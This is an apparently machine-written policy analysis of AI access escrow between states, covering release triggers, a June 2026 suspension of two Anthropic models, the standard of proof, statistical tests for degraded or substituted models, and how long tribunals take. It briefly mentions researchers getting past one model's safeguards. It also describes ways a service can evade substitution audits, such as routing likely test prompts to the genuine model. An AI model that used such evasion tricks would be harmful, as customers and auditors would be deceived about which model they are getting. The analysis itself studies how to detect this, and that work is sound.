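# Settling disputes over whether an AI access cutoff has triggered release from escrow

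## The question to be decided and why it is urgent

An AI access escrow is a proposed arrangement to protect one state against losing the advanced AI it gets from another. The supplying state would place a copy of an AI model with a neutral third party, which would hand it to the other state if the supplier later cut off access. The idea comes from commercial escrow, in which an outsider holds money, a deed or a program's source code and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. No escrow of this kind between states is publicly known, so any judgment of how one would work under strain has to rest on the rules of existing courts and tribunals and the record of comparable deals.

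The third party would hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Ordinary users don't have the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, and the developer can stop answering at any moment. A state that receives the weights but has no data centre to run them on gains very little. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with public weights, the deployment advice cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) is to use sixty-four or more specialised AI chips working together.

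Four parties have a stake in such an arrangement. The provider state is the country the AI comes from, and its government can restrict the AI. The developer is the company that trained the model and runs the service, usually a private firm that must obey the provider state's law. The beneficiary state is the one that was promised access, and the custodian is the third party that holds the weights or the keys to them. The developer is in an awkward position because its own staff would switch off the service, perhaps against the company's wishes, and the weights in escrow are its most valuable property.

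The agreement between the two states would define a release trigger, the event that entitles the beneficiary to the weights. It would also have to allow legitimate changes to the service, such as maintenance, a safety fix or the scheduled retirement of an old model. If the beneficiary reports that the trigger has occurred and the provider denies it, someone has to decide this contested release claim quickly, and the custodian has to know beforehand whose decision to follow.

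### The nearest proposals

Three pieces of writing come close to the idea, and none of them supplies a judge for it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a self-described work in progress about a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States and eight allies. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and make decryption possible only when two thirds of the founders agree. This is meant to guard against American defection, for example a seizure of the data centres once AGI exists. Any six governments that believed the United States had defected could unlock the model without proving their case to a tribunal. That works because the worried parties outnumber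 the one they worry about. With only one provider and one beneficiary, a vote would deadlock whenever they disagreed. Even among nine founders the rules conflict, because Forethought also lists releases of weights among the major decisions that need two thirds of all votes. The United States would hold 52% of those votes, so on paper it could veto a release that six other members had the keys to carry out.

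Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat escrow as a way for the United States to make rivals believe a promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke the promise. The deposit could be money, other assets or computing power, such as AI chips housed in a country over which Washington has little control. They do not discuss depositing model weights. They call the mechanism speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

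The difficulties Patell and Guest raise carry over to weights in altered form. They ask when the depositor should get its property back and how large the deposit must be, since a sum that looks huge now might be trivial to a country grown rich on AI. Weights instead lose value with age. A two-year-old model is weak security, so the provider would have to keep renewing the deposit. Patell and Guest also fear that a powerful depositor could take its property back by force. A provider of weights has less reason to try, because it keeps its own copy and stands to lose only its exclusive hold on the model. They leave it to the holder to decide that the promise has been broken, and imagine it destroying the deposit "as soon as that party notices" the breach. That may work for an invasion, but it will not work for a licensing letter, because the parties can disagree about whether the letter amounts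 to a cutoff.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* ranks the risks for a state that imports AI. The mildest is price gouging, which the state can counter by avoiding dependence on one vendor. Next is restricted supply, when the exporter throttles access to raise prices or to keep scarce computing power for itself. The worst is an outright cutoff. Leicht does not propose escrow, but an escrow would insure against a cutoff. A provider that wants to hurt the beneficiary without triggering release therefore has good reason to throttle access instead, and Leicht warns that exporters "can always feign substantive constraints outside the scope of any contract." How to test whether a service has merely got worse is a separate problem of proof.

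### The suspension of June 2026

A cutoff of this sort was hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when the United States government caused one, intentionally or not, and reversed it in under three weeks.

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that those partners included the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO. It dates the European access to 2 June, a week before Anthropic's own release date, so even a fact as simple as when access began may need settling.

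At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two of its models anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for every customer within hours. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers using the two models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

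On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named entities. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Fable 5 stayed restricted (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). So the partial clearance changed almost nothing for foreign governments. Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June, writing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

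### What the two sides would have argued

If an allied state had held an escrow agreement covering these models and filed its claim on the morning of 13 June, almost every element of the trigger would have been open to argument.

Washington could have denied that it had cut anyone off. Formally it had only imposed a licence requirement, and the company turned the models off, for Americans as well as foreigners. On that reading, the ally suffered a commercial outage that affected everyone. The ally would have answered that the order was directed only at foreigners and that the company had no other way to comply at short notice. The ally's argument is stronger, and the case fits Woodward and Rogoyski's description of a withdrawal that the law requires and the supplier cannot fix. But under an agreement whose trigger reads "discriminatory denial of access", Washington would have had a respectable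 defence.

Whether the order was lawful is a separate dispute that could easily take over the first. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply is an export, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown makes a similar point, citing three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A sensible trigger would not depend on whether the order was lawful, because the beneficiary loses access either way.

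The security reason is harder to set aside, because an agreement would probably allow safety fixes as legitimate changes. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. That concern stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and, as Rozenshtein recounts, blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

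Those tests favour Anthropic's version, though Anthropic ran them and had a great deal of money at stake. Wan and colleagues also judge that the stated reason "proved overstated." On the morning of 13 June, the ally would have had much less evidence. Anthropic had said the day before that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them, but also that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The ally could not have asked for the file from a careful official process either, because the order had gone through no interagency review, and the official responsible for export controls told Congress that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A decision-maker would have had to choose between ruling on secret evidence it could not see and ruling without regard to the reason for the order. The second course is quicker, but few provider states would agree to it.

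What the ally had lost was also open to dispute. It could still use Anthropic's older models and those of other American companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the agreement promised "access to advanced AI," the ally was arguably still getting it. If it promised the best model on general sale, the trigger had plainly occurred. But the two suspended models had been out for only three days, so the custodian quite possibly had no copy of them yet, and the remedy might have been an older model that the ally could still rent. For a defender trying to find flaws in its own software before attackers do, the difference between the best model and the next best can be the whole reason for having access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities the loss had stunted.

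Finally, the cutoff lasted only nineteen days, so any forum that needed longer would have ruled after service was restored. The length of proceedings is therefore central to assessing each existing forum. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses the episode alongside the licence requirement that the United States imposed in 2025 on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed. Because a provider can restrict access and later restore it, a trigger with a long waiting period would miss such episodes, while one with no waiting period would permanently release a model over a dispute that lasted less than three weeks.

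When the suspension ended, Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick also attached conditions, including cooperation with the government on future models, and kept the power to reimpose the controls. Does a beneficiary whose access continues on those terms have the access it was promised? A provider state would have a fair case for calling the filter a safety fix, but the continuing threat to reimpose the controls would be harder to justify that way.

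### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can release the weights when the trigger has not occurred, or refuse them when it has.

Wrongful release is permanent. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, block abusers, improve the safeguards or shut it down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the file on. A tribunal can order the beneficiary to delete its copy, but it cannot easily establish that no other copy exists. In the June case, much of Fable 5's protection came from separate filters that check requests and answers, and a state running only the weights could leave them out. If the American worry about bypassed safeguards had been sound, release would have produced a far more complete bypass than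 the one that prompted the order, so the provider's reason for the cutoff would also have been its best reason against release.

A later ruling can only partly correct a wrongful refusal. It can deliver the weights, but the beneficiary will already have gone without them during the period the escrow was meant to cover, and its hospitals, banks and network defenders will have relied on weaker tools. Weights that arrive a year late are also worth much less, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, according to an estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. If beneficiaries come to expect refusal, the escrow stops deterring anyone from cutting off access. Wrongful release would also undermine the escrow, because no provider would deposit a second model after losing the first one unfairly.

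The standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the trigger occurred, *R* the harm from a wrongful release and *F* the harm from a wrongful refusal. Release does less expected harm than refusal when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or *p* > *R* / (*R* + *F*). If a wrongful release would be nine times as harmful, the decision-maker should be more than 90% sure before ordering one. But *F* grows with every week of the cutoff, and once *R* is only three times *F*, the threshold falls to 75%. Nobody has measured either harm, and the two states would certainly disagree about the ratio, which is a good reason to settle the required level of proof, and how it changes over time, before there is a dispute.

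They would also need to settle who applies it. In Resolution 2231 of 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran under that year's nuclear deal. If a party to the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed a week later, and in the three governments' view the sanctions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September. Iran, Russia and China maintained that the notice was invalid because the three governments had broken the deal themselves and had not gone through its dispute procedure. The resolution gave no court or arbitrator the power to settle the point, and the Council could not settle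 it either because its permanent members were on opposite sides. The European Union reimposed its measures, while Russia and China continued to treat the UN sanctions as lifted. Each government could act on its own reading of the text, but a custodian holding one set of weights could not follow two contradictory instructions.

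## Proving that access was denied or degraded

A beneficiary that asks for the weights has to show five things: the provider state promised a certain level of service, the service fell short of it, the shortfall outlasted any grace period in the agreement, the provider state was responsible, and no legitimate change explains the shortfall. Outside measurement can show the shortfall and how long it lasted. Whether the beneficiary can show what level was promised depends on how well the two states drafted the agreement. The evidence on responsibility and legitimate changes is mostly in records that the provider state and the developer hold.

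A promise of "access to advanced AI" is too vague to measure. A usable promise would name a model, or a rule for picking one, such as the most capable model on general sale in the provider state. It would also set a daily volume of requests, a maximum waiting time and a minimum score on an agreed set of test questions. When the developer deposits the weights, a technical adviser could put those questions to the live service and store the answers and all the settings as a frozen baseline for later comparisons. The questions have to stay secret, because a developer that knows them can make sure the service answers them well.

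The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute a private company's conduct to a state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An export licensing letter is simpler because it is itself an act of the state. Attribution is harder when an official makes an informal phone call, or when a company does more than the law requires to stay out of trouble. The agreement could count as a denial any official measure that makes it unlawful or impractical for the developer to serve the beneficiary. This would have covered the June 2026 suspension, even though the company switched the models off itself. It would not cover a developer that leaves a market because it loses money there. The beneficiary loses access in that case too, but a provider state will understandably resist giving up a company's most valuable property over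 a business decision.

### Five ways to lose access

A full shutdown is the easiest shortfall in access to prove. Automated programs called probes can send a request every few minutes from several countries, directly and through the cloud platforms that resell the model, and record when the answers stop. If service fails everywhere at once, the cause could be a cutoff or a technical outage. An outage is the more natural explanation, and it usually ends within hours and leaves a trail of engineering notices. The government's letter distinguished the June suspension from an outage.

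A throttled service still answers, but slowly or only up to a lower daily limit. A damaged cable or a shortage of chips produces the same symptoms. A monitor can separate some of these causes by sending identical prompts at the same minute from a government account and a comparable foreign customer's account, using each account both inside the beneficiary state and abroad. If both accounts are slow only inside the state, the likely cause is the network or a geographic block. If only the government account is slow, and it is slow in both places, someone has changed how the developer treats that customer. Even then, the developer may be rationing a real shortage, so the agreement should promise the beneficiary a share of capacity as well as a speed.

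In a silent substitution, the developer serves a weaker model, perhaps an older release or a compressed copy, under the same name. Developers also do this for ordinary reasons, to save memory or cope with overload. A legitimate change should appear in a notice to customers and affect comparable customers in the provider state. A substitution made without notice and only for the beneficiary is hard to explain innocently.

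To test for stricter refusals, the monitor sends the service a fixed set of harmless requests in sensitive fields such as network defence and virology. It counts how many the service declines and compares that count with the result of the same test run from the provider state. The stricter filter introduced when Fable 5 returned applied to customers everywhere, which supports calling it a safety fix. A filter applied only to foreign governments would look like denial, unless the developer could point to abuse from those accounts.

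Tests of the existing service can't detect withheld upgrades, because the old model still matches its baseline. The proof has to come from release notes, price lists and customers in other countries. Developers often release new models in stages, and local regulation can delay them, so the agreement needs a deadline for giving the beneficiary each new model, for instance within sixty days of its general sale. It also needs a rule for models that never reach general sale, such as Mythos 5.

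### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the service used to answer 80% of the test questions correctly and the beneficiary suspects that the rate has fallen to 75%. The number of questions needed in each of two samples, one for the baseline and one for the current service, is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 0.80 and 0.75. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test for a fall, and setting *z*₂ to 1.282 gives a 90% chance of catching a real fall of this size. The result is about 1,190 questions per sample. The questions have to be independent, so the monitor can't ask 119 questions ten times each, because a model tends to get the same ones wrong every time. Smaller falls take many more questions to detect, with a drop from 80% to 78% requiring about 7,100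 per sample.

An escrow monitor would test every day, so false alarms would accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A provider state could fairly object to losing a model on such evidence. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each daily test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, *z*₁ rises to 2.935, and the required sample grows to about 2,470 questions.

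Requiring alarms on two consecutive days reduces false claims without adding questions. With the original 1,190 questions, the chance of a false claim in thirty days drops to about 7%, though the chance of catching a real fall on any given pair of days also drops, to 81%. This works only if errors on different days are independent. A monitor that reuses one small baseline that is too high by chance will get false alarms day after day, so the baseline should be large. If it is large enough for its own error to be negligible, the daily sample can shrink to about 590.

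*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a method designed for continuous monitoring, based on e-values, which average at most one as long as nothing has changed. The monitor computes each new e-value in light of the earlier results and multiplies it into a running product. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever passes 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. This suits a dispute in which one side will want to stop testing and file a claim as soon as the results appear to support it.

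A statistically significant fall can still be trivial, since even a half-point loss will be significant in a large enough sample. The agreement therefore needs a tolerance, say three points, and the test has to show that the fall exceeds it.

### Checking which model is answering

A weaker model may score almost as well on the agreed questions, so the beneficiary also needs a way to tell whether the same model is still answering. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service being tested. They compare pairs of answers position by position and count how often they agree. If one model wrote both sets, two answers from different sets should agree about as often as two from the same set. The distance between the sets is the average agreement within the first, plus the average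 within the second, minus twice the average agreement between them. Comparing the trusted copy with itself, or repeatedly shuffling answers between the two sets, shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

A test by Gao and colleagues caught compressed or watermarked versions of models with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

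*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ways around this test. When a service sent a fifth of its requests to a compressed copy and the rest to the real model, the test did no better than chance. A service can also recognise likely test prompts and send them to the real model, while sending all other requests to the substitute. It can also stop reporting the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which are the most sensitive evidence available from outside. Anthropic's interface did not report them in March 2025.

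Where a service reports log probabilities, monitoring is very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 services every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies approached for an explanation, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Most of the models involved had public weights, so users might have expected them to be more stable. An agreement that made any unannounced change a trigger for release would cause accidental releases. Detecting a change also does not identify its cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists compression, further training and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) among the many possibilities.

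Two tests from October 2026 are much stronger, in different ways. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on how models respond when asked to pick a number or a colour at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The test puts five such questions to a service fifty times each and compares the spread of answers with a stored record of 5,000 answers from the genuine model. Across 16 models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, it distinguished nearly every complete substitution from the genuine model. For the four models studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents.

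The test's weakness is false alarms. It often reported a mismatch when Miao and colleagues changed only the model's settings. Even a modest change, such as asking for answers in a particular data format, made DeepSeek's model fail almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed less often, but still failed up to 31% of audits after minor changes. A mismatch therefore justifies little more than demanding an explanation.

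In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish model substitution from ordinary changes of settings. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how unlikely it would be to produce each answer. A change of settings makes the whole batch of answers somewhat more or less likely, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusually unlikely even after accounting for that shift. They therefore adjust for the overall shift, then count the answers whose unlikelihood is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level. The service fails the test if the count exceeds the highest of the thresholds they obtained by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

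With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary commercial services checked. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of requests affected. This failure matters a great deal for an escrow, because a developer under orders to serve foreigners something slightly worse might choose exactly that substitute. The test can also flag legitimate changes. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of the short-answer audits and 99% of the long-answer ones.

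All these tests need a trustworthy reference. Commercial audits usually use the developer's official service, but in an escrow dispute that service is the one in question. The custodian could instead run the deposited weights in a secure facility and compare the answers with those of the live service, using the method of Mei and colleagues, which requires the weights anyway. For a frontier model, this means owning or renting a lot of specialised chips. Storing a few thousand reference answers on the day of deposit would be cheaper. In either case, the reference needs the same system prompt and filters as the live service, or the comparison will mostly measure differences in those.

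Passing such a test does not prove honest service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods on unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and they warn that a pass covers only the answers tested. The beneficiary can make evasion harder by mixing the test prompts into ordinary government traffic and changing them often. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware, because some recent chips can certify which software and weights they are running. In their trial with a small model on one chip, this reduced total output under heavy load by less than 3%. The custodian could check the certificate against a digital fingerprint of the deposited file to establish which model handled each certified request. But the provider has to agree to this in advance, and the certificate has to cover the filters as well as the weights.

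### When service gets worse by accident

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Users complained, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and also sells it through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so two customers using the same model could have different experiences. According to status notices quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

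The first of these lasted thirty days, longer than the suspension of June 2026. An agreement that counted any loss of quality lasting two weeks would have treated it as a cutoff, although no government had acted. The loss would also have been hard to prove from outside. If a bug ruins one request in a hundred, a pass rate of 80% falls by at most 0.8 points, and detecting that drop requires about 43,000 questions per sample by the formula above. Separate tests of each hardware platform and reseller would work better because they would mix the bad requests with fewer good ones.

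Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the problems to the bugs alone and says the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The dates and the technical explanation make this believable, but no customer could have confirmed it without the company's internal records. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company said it had found the causes and promised a full explanation the following week, which it published on 17 September. A provider state that claims an accident could reasonably be required to meet a similar timetable, with an independent adviser checking its explanation.

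### Who has to prove what

In international proceedings, whoever asserts a fact usually has to prove it. The beneficiary would have to prove what access was promised, how far the service fell short, how long the shortfall lasted, and that an official measure caused it. The provider state would have to prove that the change was legitimate, because it is relying on an exception. This division also reflects what evidence each side has, since a beneficiary can measure its own service but can hardly prove that engineers in another country had no good reason to change it.

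A recent gas dispute shows how much it can matter who bears the burden of proof, and why a provider state that bears it gains nothing by staying silent. The Russian company Gazprom had agreed to pay Ukraine's Naftogaz for pipeline capacity whether or not it used the capacity. IntelliNews' *Swiss court upholds Naftogaz's $1.3bn claim against Gazprom* (2026) reports that the tribunal found Gazprom had not proved that Naftogaz failed to make the capacity available. Gazprom had stayed away from the proceedings. Practical Law's *Swiss Supreme Court rules that non-participating respondent forfeited right* (2026) reports that when Gazprom later objected to the arbitrators, Switzerland's highest court held that it had lost the right to do so by not objecting in time.

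The developer's logs would settle many disputes quickly. For each request, they can record the time, the account, the model version, any speed limit applied and any filter triggered. But the developer is subject to the provider state's law, and a government that has just cut off service can also forbid the developer to release its logs. It would be safer for the developer to send the custodian a sealed copy every day while relations are good. The copy could leave out the content of requests, which the beneficiary will want to keep private.

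If a party withholds the logs, the decision-maker may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the logs would have hurt that party's case. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitral tribunals use as a guide, allow this when the party gives no satisfactory explanation. They also let a tribunal exclude evidence that a government has classified as secret, so a state may be able to avoid the inference by objecting on security grounds. The International Court of Justice has also been cautious about drawing such inferences. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, it accepted that a state with no access to the other's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders as secret, the Court drew no adverse conclusion. The escrow agreement should therefore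 contain its own rule. If the logs for a disputed day do not arrive within, say, 48 hours, the decision-maker presumes that they would have supported the beneficiary on every question they could have settled. That presumption could establish that a weaker model was substituted, but not that the government ordered the substitution.

Secret security reasons are more difficult to handle. Even the developer may be unable to supply them. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the June order gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern. One solution is to let the provider keep its file secret but not rely on evidence it withholds, though few governments would sign that. Another is to have an adviser with a security clearance read the file and report only whether the danger is real and whether the measure responds to it,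 but the beneficiary would then lose access because of evidence it can't answer. A time limit would make this more tolerable. An approved secret reason could delay release for thirty days, after which the provider would have to restore the service, disclose enough to defend itself, or lose the exception.

### Gazprom's missing turbine

In a similar dispute over gas in Europe in 2022, one side measured a shortfall and the other cited a technical fault. According to Stern, Yafimava and Ason (2024), in *The Uniper-Gazprom Arbitration Ruling*, Gazprom announced on 14 June that it would cut the flow through the Nord Stream pipeline from 167 million to 100 million cubic metres a day, and two days later announced a further cut to 67 million. It blamed Western sanctions for interrupting turbine repairs at a compressor station. On 14 July its export company declared force majeure, a claim that events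 outside its control excused it from delivering, and backdated the claim to 14 June. By the end of August the flow had stopped.

The pipeline had meters, so nobody disputed the size of the shortfall. The dispute was over its cause, which outsiders could not easily determine. One turbine really was stuck in Canada, and the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Curious Incident of the Nord Stream Gas Turbine*, written that July, called the technical and legal issues "very complex". Many Europeans nevertheless saw the cuts as political pressure. In September, explosions wrecked three of the four pipelines in the Nord Stream system, which gave Gazprom a far better excuse for later months than it had for June. A tribunal in an AI dispute might likewise have to judge each period separately, for example if a real security flaw came to light a month after a politically motivated cutoff.

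The German company Uniper won more than €13 billion in June 2024, almost two years after the first cut. The German government had nationalised the company well over a year earlier, after it lost Russian supplies, AP reported. The Austrian company OMV won €230 million in November 2024 for irregular deliveries to Germany, according to OMV (2024). Leaders League's *Austrian energy company OMV reports another win against Gazprom* describes a second case, over unpredictable deliveries to Austria. These results suggest that a supplier can owe damages for unreliable service even before it stops completely, which is encouraging for a beneficiary whose access is throttled.

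They are weaker evidence that the turbine story was false. The Uniper award is unpublished, so the tribunal's reasons for rejecting force majeure are unknown. Stern and colleagues also infer from the public record that Gazprom probably took no part, since the appointing authority had to choose the arbitrator Gazprom was entitled to name. The tribunal may therefore never have heard a proper defence of the technical claim.

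An earlier case had the opposite outcome. Russia decreed in March 2022 that buyers in "unfriendly" countries had to pay for gas in roubles, Finland's Gasum refused, and Gazprom cut it off. According to Stern and colleagues, a tribunal held in November that force majeure entitled Gazprom to stop supply. OSW's *Result of arbitration between Gazprom and Gasum* (2022) notes that the two companies issued contradictory statements about the ruling. Because parties may describe a ruling differently, an escrow custodian has to receive the operative part directly from the decision-maker.

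The Gasum case also shows why states can't simply copy a commercial force majeure clause into an escrow agreement. A company may have no control over its government's decree, but in an AI access agreement the government itself makes the promise. A clause that excused cutoffs required by the provider state's law would excuse nearly every cutoff the escrow is meant to insure against.

### Turning evidence into a probability

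The threshold for release is *R* / (*R* + *F*), where *R* is the harm a wrongful release would do and *F* is the harm a wrongful refusal would do. It matches the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" only if the two harms are equal.

That probability depends on both the statistical alarm and how likely the decision-maker thought a real decline was beforehand. The test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of catching a real fall is eighteen times as likely to raise an alarm if the service has got worse as if it has not. If the decision-maker initially put the chance of a real decline at one in ten, an alarm moves the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A second alarm from an independent sample raises it to 97%.

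The 97% figure covers only the shortfall. Suppose the decision-maker is also 90% sure that the provider state caused the shortfall and, if it did, 85% sure that no legitimate reason applies. Even if nobody disputes the promise or the duration, the probability that the trigger has occurred is then 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 74%. That is just below the 75% needed when wrongful release is three times as harmful as wrongful refusal. A tribunal that checked each element separately against 75% would order release, so the agreement should say that the standard applies to the whole claim.

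The last two figures are judgments about documents and motives, and another tribunal could easily put them five points higher or lower. The threshold is easier to adjust, because it depends on what the beneficiary receives. If the custodian runs the model and gives the beneficiary remote access, it can end that access if the claim fails, so granting it by mistake does far less damage than releasing the weights by mistake. If that brings *R* down to about the level of *F*, the threshold is 50%, and the 74% that was too low to release the weights is well above what temporary access requires.

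## How long existing proceedings take

A full case before an international court or tribunal usually takes two to five years. If a beneficiary state had gone to arbitration the day after the June 2026 suspension began, it would almost certainly still have been waiting for a tribunal when service returned nineteen days later.

The best evidence of how long the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, takes is the dates of individual cases. The Court's *List of All Cases* includes six that closed with a judgment between 2013 and 2015. The median time from filing to judgment was 47 months, and the mean was 69 because Croatia's genocide case against Serbia took more than fifteen years. Later cases suggest little improvement. Ukraine waited seven years, until January 2024, for judgment in a case against Russia over terrorism financing and racial discrimination.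 The Court took 26 months even in India's case about a man whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death.

Arbitration between states is too rare for good statistics. The *Annual Reports* of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) record eight interstate arbitrations in 2025 and seven in 2024. The PCA, in The Hague, administers arbitrations but has no bench of judges. *The Permanent Court of Arbitration*, by the PCA's deputy secretary-general, Doe Rodríguez (2026), lists ten arbitrations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The parties settled or dropped three, and the other seven took a median of 45 months from the notice of arbitration to the last award.

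Disputes between foreign investors and states provide much larger samples. ICSID (2026), the World Bank's centre for such cases, reports a mean of 47 months for all the arbitrations it has concluded. *Key Findings in 2021 Empirical Study* (Allen & Overy, 2021) covers 434 cases under several sets of rules. *Duration of ISDS Proceedings* (De Luca, Baltag and colleagues, 2020) uses a University of Oslo database of 635 cases.

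World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes have official time limits for most stages. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) compared those limits with the actual timing of 595 disputes. The average times for consultations, panel proceedings and appeal add up to about 27 months, though many disputes end before an appeal. The appeal figure is historical, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

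| Proceeding and source | Sample | Start and end | Duration in months | Official limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate court case (International Court of Justice) | 6 judgments, 2013–2015 | Filing to final judgment | Median 47, mean 69 | None |
| PCA law of the sea arbitration (Doe Rodríguez) | 7 contested cases that ended 2006–2019 | Notice of arbitration to last award | Median 45, mean 48 | None for the whole case |
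| ICSID arbitration (ICSID) | All concluded cases, 1972–2025 | Registration to conclusion | Mean 47 | None for the whole case |
| The same (ICSID) | The same, without cases that ended before a tribunal existed | Formation of tribunal to conclusion | Mean 43 | None for the whole case |
| Investor-state arbitration (Allen & Overy) | 434 cases to May 2020 | Whole proceeding | Median 46, mean 53 | Varies with the rules |
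| Investor-state arbitration (De Luca and colleagues) | 444 decided cases to about 2019 | Whole proceeding | Mean 45 | Varies with the rules |
| WTO consultations (Hoekman and colleagues) | 595 disputes, 1995 to mid-2020 | Request to establishment of panel | Mean 5.4 | 2 |
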